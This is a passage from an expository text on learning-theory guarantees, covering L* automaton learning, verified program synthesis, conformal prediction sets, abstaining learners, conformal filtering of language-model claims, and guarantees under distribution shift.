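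A generator with high overall density can still miss an entire topic. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, therefore arrange strings along a line or in a higher-dimensional space and measure coverage in every sufficiently large region. For strings on a line, the best guaranteed coverage can be anything from 0 to 1/2, depending on the candidate languages, and one generator achieves the best value for every possible true language. In two or more dimensions, such a generator may not exist, because the best coverage for one possible language can require worse coverage for another. A designer then has to decide which language matters more.

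None of these results limits how many invalid strings the generator outputs before it succeeds. But Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that if the list of candidates is finite, some fixed number of distinct examples is always enough for it to succeed.

### Learning an automaton by asking questions

A learner that can ask questions may be able to identify a language exactly and know that it has done so. The standard example concerns finite automata. A finite automaton has a finite set of states, including one starting state and some accepting states. For each state and symbol, it has a fixed next state. It reads a string symbol by symbol and accepts the string if it ends in an accepting state.

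A two-state automaton can recognize strings of a's and b's that contain an even number of a's. The starting state, which is accepting, means "even so far", and the other means "odd so far". Each a switches the state, and each b leaves it unchanged.

In 1987 Dana Angluin published L*, an algorithm that learns such automata from a teacher who answers two kinds of query. In a membership query, the algorithm submits a string and the teacher says whether it is in the language. In an equivalence query, the algorithm submits an automaton, and the teacher either confirms that it is correct or returns a counterexample, a string that the automaton classifies wrongly.

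L* records the answers in a table. Each row stands for a string, each column for a possible ending, and each entry shows whether the string followed by that ending is in the language. If two strings have different rows, adding some ending to both puts only one of them in the language, so the two strings must lead to different states.

To learn the language "an even number of a's", L* begins with the empty string and the empty ending. It finds that the empty string is in the language, that a is not, and that b is. Since a has a different row from the empty string, it must lead to a second state. L* then queries the two extensions of a and finds that aa is in the language and ab is not. Every extension now matches a known state, so the table determines an automaton in which a switches between the two states and b leaves the state unchanged. L* proposes this automaton, and the teacher confirms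 it. The run takes five membership queries and one equivalence query.

L* needs counterexamples to learn harder languages. *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (Mascherbauer and Aichernig, 2026) runs it on the language of strings with an even number of a's and an even number of b's. L* first proposes a two-state automaton that wrongly rejects bb. When the teacher returns bb as a counterexample, L* adds b and bb to the table. The strings a and b now have the same row, but aa is in the language and ba is not, so L* adds the ending a as a column to separate them. After a second counterexample, bab, it finds the correct four-state automaton.

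If the smallest correct automaton has n states, L* needs at most n equivalence queries. Different rows always belong to different states, so the proposed automaton never has more than n states, and every counterexample adds at least one. The running time is polynomial in n and the length of the longest counterexample. Angluin also showed that neither kind of query alone is enough for a polynomial-time algorithm.

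### What if nobody can answer an equivalence query?

The result is only as reliable as the teacher's final "yes". Suppose a device accepts strings with an even number of a's, but after 20 b's in a row it rejects everything from then on. It gives the same five answers as before, so L* proposes the same two-state automaton, and only an equivalence query can reveal the difference.

Mascherbauer and Aichernig make this dependence precise in a proof checked with the theorem prover Lean. They show that L* always stops, and that its output is never larger than the smallest correct automaton, as long as the membership answers fit some finite automaton and every counterexample is genuine. Proving that the output is correct also requires assuming that the teacher never approves a wrong automaton. Their own teacher doesn't meet this assumption. It tests each proposal on 500 random strings of ten symbols,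 so it could never detect that a device locks after 20 b's.

Angluin's 1988 paper describes what random tests can guarantee. The learner draws strings from some distribution and accepts a proposal if it classifies all of them correctly. To keep the total probability of failure below δ, the learner allows δ/2 for the first proposal, δ/4 for the second, and so on. The i-th proposal then needs (ln(1/δ) + i·ln 2)/ε tests, where ε is the tolerated error rate. With ε and δ at 5%, this is 74 tests for the first proposal and about 14 more for each later one. The learner now has only a PAC guarantee. With 95% confidence, the automaton is wrong on at most 5% of strings drawn from the test distribution, but it may be wrong on every string that the distribution never produces.

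More tests alone can't restore exactness. *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning* (2026) notes that for any finite set of tests, some wrong machine passes them all. But if the number of states has an upper limit, the W-method, described in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026), constructs a finite set of tests that every wrong machine within the limit fails.

In the two-state example, the five strings that L* has queried form such a set if the device has at most two states. Allowing one extra state raises the number of tests to 11, and k extra states require 3·2^(k+1) − 1 tests. The locking device has 41 states, 39 more than the proposed automaton, so covering every device of that size with this method would take about 3.3 trillion tests of up to 41 symbols each.

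A teacher whose answers are always correct can still reveal very little. Suppose the language consists of a single unknown string of 30 bits, and the learner may propose only languages of this kind. If it proposes a wrong string, the teacher can return that string as the counterexample, which rules out only one candidate. Angluin proves that the learner may need 2³⁰ − 1 queries, over a billion, even if it can also ask membership queries. If the learner may also propose the empty language, the only possible counterexample to that proposal is the unknown string. *Applications of Littlestone Dimension to Query Learning and to Compression* (Chase, Freitag and Reyzin, 2024) shows that random counterexamples also help. For a finite class, the learner then needs on average at most twice as many queries as the Littlestone dimension, which gives a bound of two queries in this example.

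### Programs that a verifier has checked

In program synthesis, a computer searches for a program that meets a specification. *Neurosymbolic Programming* (Chaudhuri, Ellis and colleagues, 2021) describes the traditional form, in which the specification is a set of strict logical requirements and the search covers programs in a restricted language. Because the specification is a formula, an automated verifier can answer equivalence queries.

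In counterexample-guided synthesis, a search procedure proposes a program that works on a few examples, and a verifier tries to prove that the program meets the specification on every input. If the verifier finds an input on which the program fails, that input becomes a new example and the search resumes.

Suppose a program takes two whole numbers, x and y, and the specification requires its output to be at least x, at least y, and equal to one of them. The first example is x = 3 and y = 1, and the search proposes "output x". The verifier returns the counterexample x = 0 and y = 5. "Output y" fails on the first example, so the search moves on to "if x is at least y, output x; otherwise output y". The search has used only two examples, and the verifier can prove this program correct for all of the infinitely many possible inputs by checking its two cases.

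If the verifier is sound, every program it approves meets the specification on every input, no matter how the search found it. The procedure is also certain to finish if there are finitely many candidate programs, at least one is correct, and the verifier is complete. No verifier can be both sound and complete for programs with unrestricted loops, because it could then be used to determine whether any program ever stops, which is impossible.

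The guarantee covers only what the specification states. If the specification omits the requirement that the output equal x or y, the verifier will also accept a program that outputs |x| + |y|, which returns 8 for 3 and 5.

Mascherbauer and Aichernig faced the same issue when an AI coding agent wrote some of their Lean proofs. Lean checked every step, so they didn't have to trust the agent's reasoning. They still had to check for themselves that the theorems matched what they intended to prove.

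### Search, noise and concepts nobody can write down

Finding a program can take far longer than checking it. For example, using two variables and addition, subtraction and multiplication, there are about 650,000 ways to write a formula with five operations and about 2 trillion ways to write one with ten. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe methods that use a neural network to guide the search. If a verifier checks the result, a poor prediction by the network wastes time but can't lead to a wrong program.

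Errors in the data are more damaging. If inspectors mislabel 1% of parts at random, the chance of at least one wrong label among 100 parts is about 63%. A single faulty part labeled as sound can make the learner of conjunctions delete a genuine requirement, which it cannot restore. One wrong membership answer can likewise make L* infer a state that doesn't exist. Regret bounds still hold with noisy labels, but they guarantee only that the learner does nearly as well as the best hypothesis.

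The most serious limit is that many concepts, such as "an image containing a red light", have no specification for a verifier to use. A person could answer membership queries about individual images, but couldn't answer an equivalence query, which concerns every possible image. Even membership queries can be impractical. In Angluin's example of X-rays of possible tumors, the learner would have to produce realistic images showing exactly the features it needs to test.

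## Guarantees for a single prediction

A doctor who uses a learned program to read an X-ray wants to know how far to trust its prediction for that patient. PAC bounds and mistake bounds limit how often a hypothesis errs, but they don't identify the inputs on which it errs. Two other methods attach a guarantee to each prediction. Conformal prediction outputs a set of labels that probably contains the right one. An abstaining learner answers only when its examples rule out every other answer.

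### Prediction sets

Suppose a factory has trained a network to sort parts into ten grades, and the network gives each grade a probability. The factory also has 99 calibration cases, which are parts that inspectors have graded but that it did not use in training. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes how to use these cases to obtain a guarantee.

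The factory gives each calibration part a score that measures how badly the network's output fits the part's true grade. A simple score is 1 minus the probability that the network gave to that grade. The factory then takes the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest of the n scores as its cut-off, where α is the tolerated error rate and the brackets mean rounding up. With n = 99 and α = 0.1, this is the 90th smallest score. For a new part, the factory scores each of the ten grades as if it were the true one, and outputs every grade that scores no higher than the cut-off.

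If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the output contains every grade to which the network gives a probability of at least 15%. A part with 97% for one grade gets a single grade, while a part with 60% for one grade and 25% for another gets both. The guarantee reads:

If the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, the prediction set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α.

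Cases are exchangeable if every order of them is equally probable. I.i.d. cases are always exchangeable. So are parts drawn at random from a crate without replacement, even though each draw changes what remains. If a tool wears slowly, the parts it makes are neither exchangeable nor i.i.d.

The proof uses only the ranks of the scores. If the 99 calibration parts and the new part are exchangeable, so are their 100 scores. Without ties, the new part's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (lowest) to 100. It is within the cut-off exactly when at most 89 calibration scores are lower, so its rank must be at most 90, which has a probability of 90%. Ties can only raise this probability. Without ties, the coverage for n calibration parts is never more than 1/(n + 1) above the target.

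The proof doesn't depend on the quality of the network, but the size of the sets does. A network that scored grades at random would still achieve 90% coverage, with sets that contain nine of the ten grades on average. With only eight calibration cases, the formula gives the ninth smallest of eight scores, which doesn't exist, so the method has to output every grade. An informative set requires at least nine cases for 90% coverage and 99 cases for 99% coverage.

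As with a held-out test, the calibration cases must be separate from the training data, and choosing between two networks by their errors on these cases voids the guarantee. An older version of the method, full conformal prediction, needs no separate cases, but it retrains the model for every possible label of every new input.

### What the 90% covers

The 90% is an average over calibration samples as well as over new parts. A factory that calibrates once and then grades a million parts uses the same cut-off for all of them, and that cut-off may by chance be too low. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that for i.i.d. data without ties, the coverage after calibration follows a known distribution, whatever the network. With 99 calibration cases, the standard deviation of the coverage is about 3 percentage points, and reducing it to 1 point takes about 900 cases. If the factory keeps the 99 cases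 but uses the 95th smallest score as the cut-off instead of the 90th, its coverage is at least 90% with about 97% confidence.

More seriously, the guarantee is marginal, like that of a held-out test. Coverage of 90% overall can mean 100% on four fifths of the parts and 50% on the rest. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who tells each patient the range in which their blood pressure will probably fall after treatment. The ranges can be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25, if that group is small enough.

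The guarantee doesn't necessarily hold even for the predictions that look most decisive, those with a single label. Suppose a program sorts parts into sound and faulty, and its prediction set contains both labels for half of the parts. Those sets are always right, so the overall coverage can be 90% even if the program is wrong about 20% of the parts to which it gives a single label.

Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, measured such an imbalance on a collection of 4,601 emails. He set the target error rate at 5%, calibrated a spam filter on 999 messages and tested it on another 1,000. Over eight random divisions of the data, the error rate averaged 5.75% overall, but 3.64% for legitimate email and 9.06% for spam.

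### Why no method can cover every input

The doctor's patients would prefer a conditional guarantee, with coverage of at least 1 − α at each input. Without assumptions about the distribution, this is possible only in a useless form. Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, proved this for predictions of a number, and Vovk adapted their argument to include classification:

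Suppose a method's prediction sets contain the true label with probability at least 1 − α at every input, for every distribution. Then, under any distribution that gives no single input a positive probability, the set at each input contains each possible label with probability at least 1 − α.

With ten possible grades and 90% coverage, the sets must contain at least nine grades on average. If the prediction is a number, such as a patient's blood pressure, the set must be infinitely long with probability at least 90%. A method that ignores the data does just as well by outputting every label 90% of the time and no labels the rest of the time.

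Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof. For any thickness x and grade y, there could be a second factory that is identical except that one part in a billion is a special part with exactly thickness x and grade y. Ordinary parts never have exactly this thickness, so every part of thickness x in the second factory has grade y. For the second factory, the method's set at x must therefore contain y with at least 90% probability. A sample of 1,000 parts from this factory has at most a one-in-a-million chance of including a special part. A sample without one is just like a sample from the first factory, so the method must include y with almost the same probability for the first factory too. Because special parts can be made arbitrarily rare, that probability must also be at least 90%.

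The theorem is stronger than most worst-case results because a method with this guarantee has to give uninformative sets for every continuous distribution, however well behaved, and not only for an especially awkward one.

It does not apply if every input has a positive probability, but calibration can then require an impractical amount of data. A factory that describes parts by 20 yes/no attributes could calibrate each of the 1,048,576 kinds separately, but it would need nine graded parts of each kind, more than nine million in total, before all of its 90% sets could be informative.

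Barber and colleagues asked whether it would help to weaken the guarantee to coverage of at least 1 − α in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. A crude way to achieve this is to raise the overall coverage to 1 − αδ. For 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population, that means 99.5% coverage overall. Only 0.5% of all predictions can then be wrong, so even if all of those errors fall in one group of 10%, its error rate is 5%.

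Barber and colleagues proved that for continuous inputs, no method can produce intervals that are much shorter on average. If prediction errors follow a bell curve, a 99.5% interval is about 43% longer than a 95% one. For groups as small as 1% of the population, the interval has to be about 78% longer than the 95% one.

### Groups named in advance

The crude method is the best possible because the promise covers every conceivable group, including an arbitrary collection of unrelated patients. A promise about a short list of groups is much easier to keep. If the groups don't overlap, the factory calibrates each one separately and uses the cut-off for the new part's group. The rank argument then applies within each group, so each has coverage of at least 1 − α. The factory must fix the groups before it looks at the calibration scores.

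However, each group needs its own calibration cases, and Vovk advises against groups with fewer than about 100. If one part in 2,000 is coated, the factory would have to look through about 198,000 parts from ordinary production to collect 99 coated ones. It can avoid most of this work by deliberately selecting coated parts, because the guarantee for a group requires exchangeability only within that group.

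Labels can also define the groups. To decide whether "spam" belongs in the set for a new message, the program compares the message's score only with the scores of earlier spam. When Vovk calibrated his filter this way, the average error rate was 5.10% for legitimate email and 5.15% for spam. This version also allows different error rates for the two labels, which is useful because losing a real message does more harm than letting spam through. A label with too few calibration cases is included in every set.

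Groups may overlap, as when a patient is both under 25 and a smoker. Barber and colleagues handle this by computing an interval for each sufficiently large group that contains the patient and using the longest. These intervals are close to the best of their kind if the VC dimension of the collection of groups is small compared with the number of calibration cases in the smallest group. If each group consists of all patients within some distance of a given point, the VC dimension is one more than the number of measurements per patient. Barber and colleagues prove that, once there are more than about twice as many measurements per patient as patients in the data, a guarantee for these groups that holds for all exchangeable data is again no better than the crude method.

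Another approach is to assume that the distribution of labels changes gradually from one input to the next. Lei and Wasserman divide the inputs into small cells and guarantee coverage within each cell for any distribution. Under their smoothness assumptions, coverage at each input also approaches the target as the data grow and the cells shrink. The theorem's special part violates this assumption, since its grade can be unrelated to those of parts with almost the same thickness.

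### Answering only when all hypotheses agree

A much stronger guarantee is possible if the problem is realizable. Like the halving algorithm, the learner keeps every hypothesis that fits all the examples so far. It answers only if all these hypotheses agree, rather than following the majority, and otherwise abstains.

In the realizable case, a learner that answers only when all surviving hypotheses agree is never wrong, on any input and after any sample.

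The true rule is never ruled out, so when all the remaining hypotheses agree, their answer is also the true rule's answer. This proof doesn't assume probability or exchangeability, so the guarantee still holds if the mix of inputs changes after training. A learner that is never wrong cannot answer more often than this, because if two remaining hypotheses disagree about an input, either could be the true rule and so either answer could be wrong.

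The important question is how often the learner abstains. Suppose a part is sound if it is thinner than some unknown limit. If the thickest sound part so far measured 4.1 mm and the thinnest faulty one measured 4.3 mm, the learner accepts parts up to 4.1 mm, rejects parts of 4.3 mm or more, and abstains in between.

A rank argument bounds the probability that a new part falls into this gap. It does so only if it is the thickest sound part or the thinnest faulty part among all n + 1. At most two parts qualify, so if the parts are exchangeable, the learner abstains with probability at most 2/(n + 1), which is 2% after 99 examples. If the learner receives the right answer after each part, it abstains on average at most about 14 times in the first thousand parts and 28 times in the first million. An opponent who always chooses a part from the gap can make the learner abstain every time but can't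 make it err.

For other easily learned classes, abstention is far more common. Suppose parts are sound when their thickness lies in an unknown interval, and sound parts are so rare that the sample contains only faulty ones. A very short interval could contain any thickness the learner hasn't seen, so the learner has to abstain on every new thickness. A PAC learner would reject everything and almost never be wrong. The class of rules with at most one exception among 2³⁰ inputs causes the same problem. After a million random examples, all positive, the learner still abstains on 99.9% of new inputs, because any of them might be the exception.

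*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) reports that the share of abstentions shrinks to zero for every distribution exactly when the class has a finite star number. Over T inputs, the total number of abstentions then grows at most in proportion to the star number times log T. The star number is the size of the largest set of inputs for which there is some rule such that, for each input in the set, the class contains a rule that differs from it on that input and no other in the set. It is 2 for thresholds and infinite for intervals on a continuous scale.

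The guarantee fails if the true rule lies outside the class. Suppose parts thinner than 1 mm are also faulty because they break, but none has yet appeared in the sample. Every remaining threshold accepts a 0.5 mm part, so the learner wrongly classifies it as sound. Once such a part appears among the examples, no threshold fits them all, which at least shows that an assumption was false. Mislabeled examples are as harmful, because a single one can eliminate the true rule.

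A more cautious learner keeps every hypothesis whose training error is low enough, as *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) describes. But its guarantee is weaker. *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient* (2017) requires only that, with high probability, every answer the learner gives matches the answer of the best hypothesis in the class. If the best threshold is wrong about all parts thinner than 1 mm, the learner can be wrong about them too.

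Random label noise does less damage if the true rule is still in the class. For thresholds, *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) gives a learner that tolerates any noise rate below one half. Over T rounds, apart from terms that depend on the noise, its expected number of wrong answers stays bounded as T grows, and its expected number of abstentions grows with the square of log T.

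### Filtering a language model's claims

Unanimity is not an option for language models, because nobody can name a manageable class of rules that is sure to contain the right answer to every question people ask them. Conformal prediction doesn't need such a class. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) outlines a method that Mohri and Hashimoto introduced in 2024. A program splits the model's answer into claims that can be checked separately, gives each claim a risk score, and deletes those that score above a cut-off.

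The cut-off again comes from ranks. Suppose there are 99 calibration questions with reference answers. For each one, the program finds the lowest risk score among the false claims in the model's answer. It uses the tenth smallest of these 99 scores as the cut-off and keeps only the claims in new answers that score below it. A false claim remains in a new answer only if that answer's lowest score for a false claim is among the ten smallest of all 100 scores, which has a probability of at most 10%. So the probability that every remaining claim is correct is at least 90%. If the cut-off is 0.35 and an answer has five claims with risk scores of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, the user sees the first three.

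The guarantee bounds the share of filtered answers that contain any false claim. It doesn't limit how much the filter removes, and an answer with no claims left counts as correct. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) counts a claim as correct if a scoring function, which may itself be a language model, rates it as sufficiently supported by the reference answer. If that function accepts a false claim in 3% of the filtered answers, a 90% guarantee of correctness by this measure becomes an 87% guarantee that an answer contains no false claims.

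The coverage is marginal here too. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) notes that the standard method applies one cut-off to all prompts, so answers about medicine could be much less reliable than the average. Few prompts recur often enough to calibrate separately, so the practical choice is to calibrate for broad groups, such as medical questions. The paper also considers a different guarantee. The model generates several answers to a question, and the set that passes the filter contains at least one correct answer with probability 1 − α, though the user still has to work out which answer is correct.

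## Guarantees when the data change after training

Conformal prediction, PAC bounds and held-out tests all require new cases to come from the same source as the old ones. This often stops being true once a system is in use, for example when a hospital buys a different scanner or a factory signs a new contract. A difference between the training data and the data in use is called a distribution shift.

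### Two rules with the same record

Ilievski and colleagues give the example of a classifier that learns to tell oranges from avocados by color alone, although other features would work too. Suppose every orange in the training photographs is round and orange-colored, and every avocado is pear-shaped and green. A rule based on color and a rule based on shape then both fit every training example but disagree about a round green fruit.

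Most people would trust shape because they know, though not from the photographs, that unripe oranges are green. But if the labels record which shelf a shop uses, and the shop sorts its fruit by color, the color rule is the right one. The training data are identical in both cases, so the learner treats a round green fruit the same way in both, and any answer it gives is wrong in one of them. If such fruit makes up 30% of the new photographs, the two error rates add up to at least 30%, so at least one of them is 15% or more.

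More training photographs of the same kind would not help. Unlabeled photographs from the new source would show that round green fruit has appeared, but not which label it should get. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the general result that if the training data miss some region of inputs, two problems can match in everything the learner sees and still have different labels in that region. Prediction sets face the same difficulty. *Conformal Calibration Transfer* (2026) proves that no method can guarantee nontrivial coverage without either labels from the new source or further assumptions.

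### The adaptation bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a bound that separates what a learner can measure from what it has to assume:

For every hypothesis in the class, its risk on new data is at most the sum of its risk on old data, the divergence between the old and new inputs, and λ.

The divergence is the largest change between old and new inputs in how often any two hypotheses in the class disagree. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of risk on old data and risk on new data that any single hypothesis in the class achieves.

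The proof compares the learned hypothesis h with h*, the hypothesis that achieves λ. If h is wrong about a new input, then either h* is also wrong or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on new inputs exceeds their rate on old inputs by at most the divergence. On old inputs, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so that rate is at most the sum of their risks on old data. The risk of h on new data is therefore at most its risk on old data, plus the divergence, plus the risks of h* on old and new data, which sum to λ.

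Suppose the class consists of thresholds on thickness, and thickness is spread evenly from 0 to 10 mm in old parts and from 2 to 10 mm in new ones. Thresholds at 0 and 2 mm disagree on 20% of old parts and on no new ones. No other pair's disagreement rate changes more, so the divergence is 20 points. If the learned threshold errs on 1% of old parts, and some threshold errs on 0.5% of old parts and 1.5% of new ones, the bound on the learned threshold's error on new parts is 1 + 20 + 2 = 23%.

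The learner can estimate the divergence from unlabeled inputs if the VC dimension is finite. For thresholds, with a million inputs from each source, the theorem adds less than 3 percentage points for sampling error at 95% confidence. But λ depends on the new labels, and a learner generally can't estimate it without them (Stavropoulos 2026, *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*). If a customer tightens the limit for a sound part from 4.5 to 4 mm, 5% of the old parts change their label and λ is 5%, but the measurements don't change.

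Engineers sometimes try to shrink the divergence by training a network to extract features on which old and new inputs look alike, but this can make λ larger. For example, if the network keeps color and discards shape, a green orange no longer looks unusual, but no rule based on the remaining features can tell it from an avocado.

### What unlabeled data cannot settle

A better learner might conceivably avoid the last two terms of the bound. It might also help to assume that the correct label for each input stays the same and only the mix of inputs changes, which researchers call covariate shift. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, rule out both hopes:

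Assuming covariate shift does not give a guarantee if the only other assumption is a small divergence or a small λ. In either case, there are old and new distributions such that, for every learner and sample size, some labeling of the new inputs makes the risk at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2.

Suppose a gauge has 1,000 equally spaced readings. All the old parts have odd readings and are sound, and all the new parts have even readings. Any range of readings contains nearly the same share of old and new parts, so the divergence for thresholds is only 0.2 percentage points. Yet the new parts could all be sound or all be faulty, and covariate shift holds either way because no old part shares a reading with a new one. The learner's error rates in the two cases add up to 100%.

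A small λ isn't enough either. In the fruit example, the true rule makes no errors on old or new data, so λ is zero, but the learner can't find out which rule is true.

The gauge example is contrived, but the same weakness is common. When inputs rarely repeat, as with photographs, almost any set of new labels is compatible with covariate shift. The adaptation bound does give a guarantee when the divergence and λ are both small, but assuming covariate shift as well does not strengthen that guarantee.

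Ben-David, Luu and colleagues also show that reweighting, a popular remedy, can increase error. It gives more influence to old examples that resemble the new inputs. Suppose the thicknesses of old parts are spread evenly from 0 to 10 mm, only parts between 7 and 9 mm are faulty, and the learner has to choose a thickness below which it accepts parts. The best choice is 7 mm, which errs on 10% of old parts. Now suppose all the new parts are between 9 and 10 mm thick. The learner has the same data whether these parts are sound or faulty. Reweighting cuts the error rate from 100% to zero if they are sound, like the old parts of that thickness, but raises it from zero to 100% if the standard has changed and they are faulty.

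### Assumptions that restore a guarantee

If covariate shift holds and no kind of input becomes more than B times as likely, the error rate grows at most B-fold, because the inputs on which the hypothesis errs become at most B times as likely in total. With B = 10, an error rate of 1% becomes at most 10%. The error rate can grow by the full factor of B, as in the earlier example, where the share of coated parts rose 400-fold, from one in 2,000 to 20%, and so did the error rate of a hypothesis that failed only on them. If a kind of input is entirely new, no finite B exists.

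Importance weighting uses the same ratios to estimate the new risk from old labeled data. It multiplies the loss on each old example by how much more common that kind of input has become. The estimate is right on average, but a few examples can dominate it. A test on 3,000 old parts contains 1.5 coated parts on average, each with a weight of 400. For the same hypothesis, the estimated error rate is 13% if the test contains one coated part, 27% if it contains two, and zero if it contains none. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) reports that the usual conditions for this method often fail in practice, and develops a version that allows unbounded ratios. Ben-David and Urner prove in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the number of examples needed can grow without bound as the number of possible inputs grows, even under strong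 assumptions about how the sources are related and with a small class that contains a perfect rule for the new data. Most of these examples can be unlabeled.

Another assumption is label shift, in which the proportions of the labels change but the inputs with each label look the same. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that calibrating each label separately then remains valid. Vovk's spam filter would keep its 5% error rates if the amount of spam doubled, as long as the spam itself didn't change. But the learner can't confirm either covariate shift or label shift from old labeled data and new unlabeled inputs.

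Distributionally robust training minimizes the worst risk over a stated set of distributions. If the set contains every mix of coated and uncoated parts, the worst risk is the risk on the worse group. A hypothesis that errs on 3% of coated parts and 1% of uncoated ones has a risk of at most 3% for any mix. If the set instead contains every distribution in which no input becomes more than ten times as likely, the worst risk is the average loss on the worst tenth of the inputs. The guarantee doesn't cover distributions outside the set, such as one with a new kind of coating.

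Labels from the new source make all of these assumptions unnecessary. If the model makes no errors on 300 new parts, the rule of three bounds its error rate at 1% with 95% confidence. If new labels are scarce, the learner can minimize a weighted average of its old and new error rates. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues show that this average differs from the new risk by at most the weight on old data times the sum of the divergence and λ. In the example with a divergence of 20 points and a λ of 2 points, a weight of 30% on old data limits the difference to 6.6 points, before sampling error.

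### Refusing single inputs

Sometimes nobody can label the new data. For example, a messaging platform may train a filter on public messages but have no right to let people read private ones. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, prove a guarantee for this situation by allowing the learner to refuse some inputs. It receives labeled old examples and unlabeled new inputs, and a single rule in the class must give the correct labels for both:

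If the true rule belongs to a class of finite VC dimension, then with probability at least 1 − δ, a learner with enough examples refuses at most a fraction ε of inputs from the old distribution and answers wrongly on at most a fraction ε of inputs from the new one. This guarantee holds for any old and new distributions.

The unlabeled inputs are essential. In the earlier case of an unknown interval and a sample of only faulty parts, a learner that required unanimity had to abstain on every new thickness. If the learner has 1,000 such examples and also has the thicknesses of 1,000 new parts, it can abstain on every gap between neighboring old examples that contains more than ten new parts, and call all other parts faulty. The true interval lies inside one gap, so the learner makes at most ten errors on the new parts. If the new parts come from the old source, such gaps are rare, and the learner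 abstains on only about 0.6% of the new parts.

Their general algorithm, Rejectron, starts with a hypothesis h that fits the old examples. It then searches the class for another hypothesis that agrees with h on every old example but disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the new inputs. If it finds one, it refuses all new inputs on which the two disagree and repeats the search on the rest. It stops when it finds no such hypothesis, which takes at most 1/ε rounds. In the fruit example, if h is the color rule, the search could find the shape rule, and the learner would then refuse round green fruit.

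The proof uses the fact that the true rule agrees with h on every old example, so it is one of the candidates in each search. When the algorithm stops, the true rule therefore disagrees with h on at most a share ε of the new inputs that the learner still answers, and those disagreements are the errors. The algorithm never refuses an old training example, so it will rarely refuse other inputs from the old distribution.

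With a million old and a million new examples, the guarantee for intervals is at most 3.1% errors and 1.5% refusals, at 95% confidence. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that errors and refusals sometimes cannot shrink faster than √(d/n), where d is the VC dimension and n is the number of labeled examples. Halving them can therefore take four times as much data, versus about twice as much when the source stays the same.

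A similar bound holds even against an adversary who knows h, the training data and the algorithm, and can replace any test inputs. In one experiment, Goldwasser and colleagues trained a classifier on handwritten letters and filled the test set with copies of images it misclassified. Methods that evaluate each image separately can't defend against this, but a version of Rejectron refused mostly the copies.

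The error bound counts wrong answers as a share of all new inputs, including the refused ones. If a learner refuses 90% of the new inputs and answers another 2% wrongly, a fifth of its answers are wrong. The share of new inputs it refuses can exceed ε by up to the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the old and new probabilities of any set of inputs. If the share of coated parts rises from nearly zero to 20%, the learner may refuse them all.

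Noise weakens the guarantee. If the best rule errs on 1% of inputs in both sources, errors and refusals must in some cases total about 10%. Goldwasser and colleagues advise against using the method where refusals would fall mainly on one group of people, as with a face classifier trained mostly on light-skinned faces. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends the approach to sequences of decisions, where a learner imitates an expert and then must act in an environment that responds differently.

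### Accepting or rejecting the whole source

Rejectron has to find the hypothesis with the fewest errors on arbitrary labeled data, which is NP-hard for some very simple classes. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) shows that a learner that tolerates noise in only one of the two labels is enough to solve the problem Rejectron solves, and that learning with such noise is equivalent to that problem. But even for conjunctions, this is at least as hard as PAC learning DNF formulas, for which nobody knows a fast algorithm.

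Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, therefore define an easier task. The learner examines the unlabeled new inputs and then either accepts the new source as a whole or rejects it:

With probability at least 1 − δ, if the learner accepts, its hypothesis has risk at most ε on the new distribution. If the new inputs have the same distribution as the old ones, the learner accepts with probability at least 1 − δ.

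This version requires one rule in the class to be correct for both sources, but it assumes nothing about the new inputs. The learner may reject a harmless shift. Checking directly whether two distributions are equal can take a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of attributes, so the learner checks only the properties that matter for its class.

For instance, suppose that all combinations of 20 yes/no attributes are equally common in training, and that the true rule is a conjunction. If the rule has four requirements or fewer, at least 6.25% of the old parts are sound. If a much smaller share is labelled sound, the rule must have at least five requirements. Any five of them hold together for 1/32 (about 3.1%) of the old parts. The learner then checks whether each combination of up to five attributes is as common among the new parts as among the old. This requires comparing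 21,699 frequencies, far fewer than the 1,048,576 kinds of part. If they match, those five requirements also hold together for about 3.1% of the new parts, so the hypothesis "every part is faulty" is wrong for at most about 3.1% of them, however much the new distribution differs in other ways.

The general method finds polynomials in the attributes that lie just above and just below the true rule. These bounds hold at every input, so they hold under any new distribution. If the average values of products of attributes match between the old and new data, the gap between the polynomials stays small on average, and a polynomial that fits the old labels will also fit the new ones.

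### Which classes are affordable

The early tests could reject a whole source because of a tiny shift. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) gives versions that accept small shifts. It also gives the first efficient algorithms for several standard classes that can refuse individual inputs. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) then greatly reduced the running time for DNF formulas, using an algorithm that removes new inputs that make certain averages too large. The table shows how running times grow with the number of attributes d and the error level ε. The exponents leave out constant factors and some logarithms.

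| Class of rules | Training inputs | Accept or reject the source | Refuse single inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
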